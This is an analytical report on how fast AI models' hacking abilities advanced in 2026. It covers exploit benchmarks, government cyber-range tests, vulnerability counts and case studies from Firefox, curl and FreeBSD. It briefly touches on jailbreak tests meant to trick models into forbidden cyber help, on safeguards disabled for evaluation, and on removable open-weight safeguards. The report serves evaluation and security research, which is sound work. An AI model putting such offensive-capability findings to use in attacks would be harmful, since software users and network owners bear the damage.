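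AISI grades its 96 capture-the-flag tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines four levels. People with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as data analysts, can usually solve tasks at the lowest level. Apprentice tasks require one to three years' experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

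Cybench, a public benchmark, contains 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. AI scored higher on it in 2025 than forecast, and according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview then nearly saturated it.

CyberGym is closer to real security work because it uses 1,507 flaws that people found in actual programs. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write code that makes the program crash. The crash counts only if it no longer happens in the repaired version, which shows that the model used the flaw it was given. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague for this task, so a perfect model would score about 95%. It suspects the maximum is even lower because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When any crash counts, the best models succeed more than 95% of the time, so some of their remaining failures on CyberGym are crashes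 caused by a different flaw.

Two newer benchmarks require more than a crash, which is only a proof of concept. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It awards points for 16 capabilities on the way to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever program the attacker chooses. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from V8, the Linux operating system and ordinary programs, and gives credit only for arbitrary code execution. It switches off the standard protections that ExploitBench leaves on, but its creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can be used to achieve arbitrary code execution at all, so a perfect score would be roughly 65%.

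| Benchmark | What the model must do | Tasks | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve competition puzzles | 40 | Saturated |
| CyberGym | Crash a program through a described flaw | 1,507 | Probably saturated |
| ExploitBench | Exploit flaws in V8, with credit for partial progress | 41 | Saturated |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a wider range of flaws, with no partial credit | 898 | Not saturated |
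| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | Retrieve flags at four levels of difficulty | 96 | Longest tasks nearly saturated |

ExploitBench soon could no longer separate the best models. In July 2026, as The Decoder reported, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on it. That autumn, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. OpenAI therefore also used a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model, reports that it scored 39.0% on this version and 42.4% on ExploitGym. If the ExploitGym figure counts all 898 flaws, the model exploited about two-thirds of the exploitable ones.

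Security companies had the same problem earlier with public tests. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). By late 2025 his team considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless".

A saturated benchmark is useless for ranking the best models, but it still shows a minimum level of AI ability, which matters when many people can reach it. The research institute RAND gave people difficult capture-the-flag tasks, eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technical users, some of whom had a background in security, found the tasks very hard. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that users with no such expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour with Claude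 Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The models improved between the tests, but an agent also replaced the chatbot, so the gain can't all be credited to better models.

### Combining fifteen benchmarks into one index

In June 2026 Epoch AI merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, the Cyber-ECI, to find out whether Mythos Preview was really exceptional. The index adapts a method from educational testing, item response theory, which lets an examiner compare pupils who sat different exams. In a simple version, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

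score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores at once. Researchers can then compare two models that have few benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks those two took.

The formula also shows that saturation makes models harder to tell apart. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, two models with abilities of 4 and 6 score 98.2% and 99.8%. If one task in twenty is faulty, the scores drop to about 93% and 95%, which most readers would call a tie. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 5 and the same slope, the two models score 27% and 73%.

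Epoch AI drew a straight line through the best models since early 2025 and estimated when it would have reached each new model's ability. By that measure, Mythos Preview arrived about 7 months early, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months early, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap slightly, but the order of the two models is more certain than the overlap suggests, because both estimates depend on the same line and an error in it would move them in the same direction.

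Observers had called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal partly because they confused Mythos Preview with an early checkpoint of it (a version saved before training was finished), and partly because they used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The early checkpoint that AISI first tested completed the simulated network "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as GPT-5.5. A newer checkpoint that AISI received later completed it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would produce a gap that large in Mythos Preview's favour about 18% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second network, on which GPT-5.5 failed every time.

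The index describes a model's hacking ability with one number. This is partly justified, because models that do well on one cyber benchmark usually do well on the others, but it fails when skills develop separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of narrow tasks. Average success rose from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion (escaping detection). Epoch AI's index is made mostly of exploit benchmarks, so it would show the gain in exploitation but not that evasion had barely improved.

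The index also assumes that the scores are comparable. Most of the benchmarks allow one attempt per task, while OpenAI's own simulated networks allow sixteen. The index can account for this difference by treating benchmarks that allow more attempts as easier, provided that every model gets the same number of attempts on a given benchmark. It can't correct for developers who test their own models with better tools or larger token budgets than others use.

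Missing scores are a further weakness, since developers decide which results to publish. Most of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's networks and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 financial programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and reported the model's perfect score on it, but outsiders created the other three. One omission probably worked against Anthropic, because Epoch AI couldn't include the second AISI network without an average number of completed steps.

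The trend line covers little more than a year of models, and the "7 months ahead" figure would change if the line's slope did. A straight line on this index means that the odds of success multiply at a constant rate, so the usual warning about scales applies. Epoch AI's estimate is good evidence that Mythos Preview beat the recent trend in exploit development, but much weaker evidence of where the trend went afterwards.

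### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

Cyber ranges are harder to saturate than puzzles because the model has to keep an attack going. AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack begins from an existing foothold.

At the end of March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that no public model had completed a simulated attack on a company from start to finish. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the best models had gone from almost no progress to more than half of the attack in eighteen months, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Within weeks, AISI announced that Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones". By late July, four publicly released closed models had done so.

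| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not given | 6 |
| Most capable American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

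AISI acknowledged a weakness in both ranges. Their designers had planted a route through the network, so the models only had to find it. A real company doesn't arrange its security mistakes in a sequence, and a model might do well on these ranges by recognising the clues that puzzle-makers typically leave.

### "Zero Energy"

AISI's next range, "Zero Energy", had no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was built to test whether a model could find its own way through a company network whose designers had analysed the likely threats and had the NCSC review the design for security. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The work took five months.

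AISI ran three OpenAI models on it and published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

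EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so that run doesn't count against the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The model may not always succeed, but if its true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts. The range is therefore saturated as a pass-or-fail test for these two models. It still distinguishes them by time and cost, since the newer model took little more than a third of the time and cost 39% as much.

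AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, none of which it had seen in its ranges before. This behavior is evidence against the suspicion that they had merely followed clues. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April.

Irregular's tests support that description, though the numbers are less dramatic. Its FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". On CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra.

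### Open-weight models on the same tests

Results for open-weight models show how quickly an ability becomes available to people whom no developer can monitor. In AISI's July comparison, GLM-5.2, then the best open model at hacking, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on capture-the-flag tasks, a lag of four months. On "The Last Ones" it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and overall it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI can't tell whether such models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

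DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. But at list prices, a 100-million-token run cost only about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for either Opus model. An attacker who can make 70 attempts with a weak model for the price of one with a strong model may not need the strong one, unless the weak model always gets stuck in the same place.

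Later that month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones" and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That success came about three months after Mythos Preview's first, but it is poor evidence of a three-month gap, because a model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The gap was wider in exploit development. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

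In December AISI tested a successor on three new ranges with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open model, released in October with weights in November, roughly equalled a closed model from June. Neither completed the hardest range. The lag has therefore stayed at about four or five months, within AISI's July estimate. Since the frontier moved quickly over that period, the open models must be improving about as fast as the leaders. The spring's jump in ability, which at first seemed limited to one or two companies, has now spread to a model that anyone can download.

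### Undefended networks, missing safeguards and a head start

The most serious objection to these results is that nobody was defending the networks, including "Zero Energy", which had stronger protections than the earlier ranges. A median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra almost two days, which would have given a watchful security team many chances to notice the attack. In March the NCSC said that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular's flat scores for evasion suggest that at least one newer model had not improved much at avoiding detection, though they come from a small set of tasks.

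AISI doesn't claim otherwise, and many real networks also lack a watchful security team. The range results are evidence of what models can do to a reasonably well-built network that nobody is watching, but not of how often the same models would succeed against an alert defender. The objection matters less for the pace of progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol also faced no defenders and still failed, so their absence can't explain why GPT-6 Astra did better.

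AISI discovered that a setup error had given the models more starting access than it intended. This weakens the claim that they could break into such a network from the planned starting point. But if GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, had the same extra access, then that access alone wasn't enough to solve the range. A rerun with the error corrected would show how much the extra access helped the other two models.

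AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the models. The safeguards make a considerable difference. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. The less capable GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure how fast AI is improving, because a refusal shows nothing about ability. Safeguards may also lead sensible observers to expect too little. A security professional who tries the public version may get a refusal or a weaker answer, and reasonably report that the model isn't much use for attacks. Safeguards don't reliably prevent misuse of open-weight models, because users can remove them. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

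Few organisations run tests of this kind. Most of the range results come from AISI alone, and all three models tested on "Zero Energy" came from OpenAI, though AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. CAISI also took part in the Kimi K3 assessment, which gives some protection against one institute's mistakes. Irregular's separate benchmarks support the same conclusion, but Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation. Testers could still share an error wherever they depend on developers for access to models with the safeguards off. However, AISI has no product to sell, and it has published failures as well as successes.

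The objection about training data applies mainly to the public benchmarks. Old flaws and competition puzzles often have published solutions, which a model may have read. Memory may explain part of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and its 39.0% on the rebuilt version, which uses flaws less than three months old. But the newer flaws may also be harder. The original 41 were all known or strongly suspected to allow arbitrary code execution, and if the new ones were not chosen by the same standard, no model could score 100% on them. Even if 39% is the fairer figure, it would be a high score for a skill that older models barely had.

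This objection applies much less to "Zero Energy", because AISI had only just built it and had planted no solution that could leak. FrontierCyber uses real products with no known solution. A model can't recall a solution that nobody has found, although it can benefit from having read about thousands of similar problems, as human experts do.

Irregular and AISI seem to disagree about how far the new ability extends. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and hardened targets are part of that definition. A model qualifies as "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can develop, with no human help, working exploits of every severity in many hardened, real and critical systems. The second is that it can plan and carry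 out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. "Zero Energy" is relevant to the second condition, while the unsolved "Elite" challenges count against the first. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends largely on the meaning of "hardened", which can describe both a carefully secured company network and the best-protected products in the world.

### From no runs to all of them

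GPT-5.6 Sol didn't solve "Zero Energy" in any of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every attempt that finished. The two models can't be much more than half a year apart, since GPT-5.6 Sol followed GPT-5.5, which dates from the spring of 2026. Such a large improvement in that time looks like a break in the trend.

An attack with many steps fails if any step fails, so gradual progress can produce a sudden result. Suppose a range has 32 steps and a model is equally likely to fail at each one.

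| Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 44% |
| 1.25% | 67% |
| 0.6% | 82% |

Each row halves the failure rate, so the improvement is steady. An evaluator who makes ten attempts with each model will usually see no successes in the first two rows, a couple in the third, and a majority in the last two. AISI's data for "The Last Ones" roughly follow this pattern. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22 to 28.5, while complete attacks rose from 0 to 3 to 6 or 7 in ten. If every step were equally hard, a model that completes 3 runs in 10 should average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that the later steps were harder than the early ones.

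People who make this argument tend to overlook that smooth progress also predicts intermediate results. In the table, it takes three halvings of the failure rate to go from 19% to 82%, so some models should land in between. None of the three models on "Zero Energy" did. The curve behind time horizons implies an even more gradual rise. To go from a 10% chance of success to 90%, the odds must rise 81-fold. With a slope of 1, the time horizon would have to double 6.3 times, which would take two and a half years at AISI's pace of 4.7 months per doubling.

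But those curves describe averages over many tasks, and a single task usually has a much sharper threshold, as GPT-5's results on METR's two-hour tasks showed. If a range depends on one or two crucial insights, a slight improvement in a model can raise its success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Results from three models are too few to show whether "Zero Energy" is like that, so they can't be converted into months of progress.

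Benchmarks with many tasks measure speed better because their thresholds fall at different points. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the odds of success rose about 3.5-fold on FrontierCyber and about 3.9-fold on CyScenarioBench. Assuming a slope of 1, these gains equal roughly two doublings of the time horizon, or eight or nine months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time. This conversion is rough because averaging over easy and hard tasks makes gains look smaller than they are on any one task, and because the tasks are not AISI's. The figures are consistent with progress somewhat faster than the earlier trend, but they don't support the idea that hacking ability multiplied many times over between the two releases.

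"Zero Energy" is instead valuable because it showed that AI can beat a target that earlier models could not. That disproves the prediction that AI would need planted clues for years to come, whatever the shape of the progress curve.

### What the evaluators expected

Henry de Zoete, the head of AISI, said the models solved the range the first time the institute tested them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," he added. Since AISI follows AI's hacking ability more closely than almost anyone outside the companies, its surprise appears strong evidence that even experts underestimate progress.

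There are good reasons to take it seriously. AISI had seen models solve "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" within weeks of each other in the spring, so it had strong reason to make the next range hard. It also spent five months on the project, with help from an outside firm, which is better evidence of a sincere expectation than a remark in an interview. And it erred in the same direction as the Cybench forecasts for 2025, which people did write down in advance.

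But de Zoete revealed the expectation only after the result, and he gave no date or probability, so nobody can say how large the error was. AISI misjudged badly if it had expected the range to last two years, but it was only mildly unlucky if it had hoped for six months and thought an early solution quite possible. Models also improve predictably while a test is being built. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months slightly more than doubles in five months, so a range designed to defeat the models of early summer would have faced models with about twice the horizon when it opened. Designers who plan for current models, rather than allowing for this trend, will be surprised every time.

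AISI may also have judged AI's speed correctly but misjudged how hard its own test would be for AI. Irregular's results on FrontierCyber show how difficult this is to predict. The benchmark sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" ones, 15% of the "Medium" and 17% of the "Hard". GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, but more of the hard ones (39%) than of the medium ones (30%). If experienced designers can misorder their tasks, a range that AI completes earlier than expected may simply have been easier for AI than it looked to people.

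As with forecasts, the choice of which tests to count affects the conclusion. A fair tally would need the expected lifetime of every range, including any that lasted longer than expected. It would also count tests that models have not yet beaten, such as the "Elite" challenges and the range that neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed.

The surprise is therefore modest evidence of underestimation, stronger than a commentator's astonishment but weaker than a scored forecast. AISI could easily get better evidence by asking each staff member, before the first run on its next range, to write down the chance that some model will solve it within three, six and twelve months. It could then publish these forecasts alongside the results.

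## Vulnerabilities found in real software

AISI built its simulated networks for testing, so a sceptic can ask whether real targets would be harder. Flaws found in deployed software seem to resolve that doubt, because nobody planted them and real users depend on the programs. The programs' maintainers can check a model's report of a flaw, and most of them have no stake in an AI company's reputation.

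But unlike a benchmark score, which is the share of tasks solved, a count of flaws found leaves out the flaws that remain, including those in code nobody has searched. It also leaves out the false alarms and the money and hours spent on the search.

### CVE counts in 2026

The public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities gives each entry a CVE number and usually a severity rating. In June 2026 Epoch AI counted the entries rated high or critical, the top two of four levels, from 21 large software makers and projects, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A later count by Epoch AI (2026) found about 1,550 such entries from the same organisations in June and 2,500 in July, roughly five times their highest monthly count before Mythos Preview. Microsoft's monthly fixes for July covered 622 vulnerabilities, according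 to Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute, a security training body.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) extends the record to every organisation that issues CVEs. In 2025 these organisations published an average of 1,634 entries a month rated high or critical in severity.

| Month of 2026 | High and critical CVEs | Multiple of the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April | 2,561 | 1.6 |
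| May | 3,247 | 2.0 |
| July | 5,421 | 3.3 |
| August | 7,045 | 4.3 |
| October | 8,492 | 5.2 |
| November | 7,995 | 4.9 |

The rise began before the 7 April announcement. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview by then, but other people were also searching with other models. In May the increase was larger among the 21 big organisations (3.6 times their baseline) than overall (2.0 times). Several of the 21 belonged to Project Glasswing, which gave them free use of a better model.

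From April to August the total doubled about every 2.7 months, faster than any time horizon. From August to November it grew by only 13%, although OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6 Astra arrived that autumn. The count evidently doesn't follow AI's ability closely, since it also depends on how many flaws people can check, repair and publish in a month.

CVE counts are also hard to compare because projects assign CVEs differently. The Linux kernel project began issuing its own in February 2024 and soon assigned them to thousands of routine fixes, which inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025. Mozilla groups bugs found by its own staff, so a single CVE for Firefox 150 covers 154 bugs.

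### More searching or better searching

Suppose one run of a model has a chance p of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of n independent runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, ten runs find the flaw about 10% of the time. A better model with a p of 5% finds it about 40% of the time in ten runs, but the old model reaches the same rate with 51 runs. Someone who sees only the list of discoveries can't tell whether the model improved or was run more times.

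Project Glasswing changed both the model and the amount of searching. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and several dozen less serious flaws. The successful run cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. At about $20 a run, the programme's $100 million in credits would pay for five million runs. Older models can also help fix many flaws when many people use them. According to Anthropic, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks.

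Carlini and colleagues did hold the number of runs fixed in one comparison. They gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the severity of the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced some 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, while Mythos Preview produced 595, a little over twice as many. At the most severe level, complete control of the program, the older models had none and Mythos Preview had ten. The runs may have differed in cost, and Anthropic designed and scored the test. Still, the results suggest a moderate gain in finding faults and a much larger one in exploiting them.

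A competition with planted flaws can measure what share of them a system finds, because the total is known. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws, roughly four-fifths of the total, and repaired 43. At the semi-final a year earlier, the entrants had found 37%. The finalists also discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. These systems combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes, so the results don't show how much the models contributed. They do show that AI-based systems could find most of the planted flaws eight months before Mythos Preview.

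### What changed at Firefox

The best public record for a single piece of software is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox. A chart that Willison (2026) discusses in a post of the same title shows 25 fixes in January 2026, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla breaks down April's fixes by source, but describes three of the sources only as roughly a third of 111 fixes each.

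| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's AI pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of them. But the last two rows add up to 78, three times January's total from all sources. More people were looking, and some of the outside reporters were probably using AI too.

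Mozilla attributes its results to better models and better scaffolding. In its early trials, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful. In February 2026, after Anthropic sent it a batch of bug reports, Mozilla built a scaffold in which the model writes and runs a test to confirm each suspected flaw. Engineers first supervised Opus 4.6 in this scaffold, then ran many copies at once, each searching one file. When Mythos Preview became available, they used it in the same setup.

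In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, uses the monthly totals to separate the causes. He thinks the scaffold with Opus 4.6 explains the rise from about 25 to 65 fixes a month, and Mythos Preview explains most of the later rise. He concludes that both mattered a great deal. That is reasonable, but each rise had more than one possible cause, because the scaffold and Opus 4.6 were introduced together and Mozilla was expanding its search at the time of the second rise. Mozilla doesn't report how many runs each model had. It also counts bugs when a fix ships, so April's total may include bugs found earlier.

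Anthropic's comparison has the same problem. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. It puts the earlier count at 22 flaws in two weeks, which makes the ratio about 12. If the model contributed a factor of 2.3, as in the test with equal runs, the scaffold and extra searching account for the remaining factor of about five. This is a rough guess, because the equal-run test used other programs and counted crashes. Mozilla could measure the model's contribution by running both models on an old version of Firefox with the same scaffold and budget.

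The average severity of the flaws stayed about the same. Mozilla rated 14 of the first 22 as high severity (64%) and 180 of the later 271 (66%). Only three CVEs credited Claude, and they came from an earlier batch, so they don't support the inference in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* that many of the 271 were probably minor. Mozilla assigns a "high" rating from the type of crash, without building an exploit, so the rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over the browser. An attacker would usually need several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of defence. Mozilla's logs show the models repeatedly trying one route that a past redesign had closed.

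The gap is far wider for exploits. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in Anthropic's repeat of the experiment, and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test, explains that the models start with 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found, so finding more flaws can't explain the difference. But the models attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine in isolation, so a successful exploit would still have faced the browser's other defences.

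### One flaw in curl

The best-known evidence against Mythos Preview comes from curl, a data transfer tool with an estimated thirty billion installations. Somebody with access ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). Lead developer Stenberg and curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the new model was "primarily marketing".

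The main reply, which Stenberg also gives, is that earlier tools had already found the flaws that were easy to find. Epoch AI goes further and suggests that those tools had found every vulnerability Mythos Preview could otherwise have found. On this view, curl was such a hard test that a poor result there is weak evidence of the model's value elsewhere.

Later events complicate both positions. By the end of May, curl had twelve more confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, which would bring the year's total to thirty. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the total had reached 81 by November. Some of the roughly fifty later flaws may be in new code, but probably not all of them are. If not, curl still had many flaws to find in May, and a single scan by Mythos Preview missed them.

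The people who found the later flaws had many tools and kept searching, and Stenberg says that AI played some part in every recent report. The curl case is therefore fair evidence that one pass by Mythos Preview was nothing special on this code, but it does not suggest that AI had stopped being useful there. However, the flaws were minor, and as of May, curl had published no high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

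### What AISLE told its small models

The other main sceptical case comes from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In April 2026 its founder, Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight small or cheap models tested had recognised Anthropic's flagship discovery, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could let an attacker take over a machine. One of the models cost only 11 cents per million tokens.

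The models had a lot of help. Fort showed them the one faulty function, explained that it handled data from the network, told them which length value came from the incoming message, and asked them to look for security flaws. Fort says the test didn't measure whether they could search a whole program. Only one of the eight models recovered the full chain of reasoning for the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

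A reader then pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired function, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that calls everything vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight.

False alarms matter much more when nobody has narrowed the search. The FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 source files. Suppose that 35 of them contain a serious flaw, and that a model flags all 35 but also 10% of the rest. It would return about 3,500 false alarms, or about 100 for each real flaw.

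*System Over Model* describes a second experiment by Fort, which answered much of this criticism. It used a simple scanner in which a cheap model summarises each file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. Given the whole 1,653-line file, six models detected the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and they wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the repaired version. Fort then ran OpenAI's smallest model on every file in the kernel. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with the help of coding assistants. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one bug, and the project's security team began investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. The experiments took place over a weekend and cost less than $100 in model use.

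That is good evidence that a cheap model in a suitable scaffold can find new flaws in important software, but it doesn't show that such a model would have found the ones Anthropic reported. Fort tuned the scanner's instructions to the kind of memory error involved, and doesn't say whether the flagship flaw would have ranked among the 30 or 40 that got a closer look. The scanner also missed some flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. None of the small models built a working exploit in either experiment.

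AISLE's earlier record may be the stronger argument. Fort says its full system had been credited with more than 180 CVEs since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL. The security company VulnCheck mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. If AI could already find such flaws in 2025, Mythos Preview looks like less of a leap in finding them, but anyone who first took notice in April had been underestimating AI for months. Wiblin similarly suggests that people may simply have been "sleeping on AI and cyber".

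### How many of the reports are real

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they considered high or critical in severity. Most of the evidence is private because it concerns the partners' own products. Anthropic's scans of open-source software are easier to check. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them.

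| Reports | Who judged them | Share judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| 112 Firefox bugs from Opus 4.6 | Mozilla | 100% |
| 6,376 open-source findings from Claude models | Firms working for Anthropic | 94% |
| Findings in Palo Alto Networks' products, from several models | The company | about 70% |
| 45 curl reports from an Anthropic service, November 2026 | curl's maintainers | 91% as problems of any kind, 11% as vulnerabilities |

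The rates differ partly because "valid" means different things. For the memory errors in the first row, a standard tool can confirm automatically that a bug is real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% in the second row includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The firms also review the most serious-looking findings first, so that rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they haven't reviewed.

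The number of vulnerabilities found in curl depends heavily on how the term is defined. Of the 45 claimed, Stenberg's team accepted five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found no real problem in the other four. The project had recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, which lowered the share it accepted.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Axios that it had found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of the models' reports were false, though that share fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems.

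It is less certain how severe these flaws are than whether they are real. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports. They wrote that if that rate held for the rest, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws. But by late May, reviewers had examined a larger sample of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62.4%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own code, but counts of "serious" flaws based only on the model's rating are probably too high.

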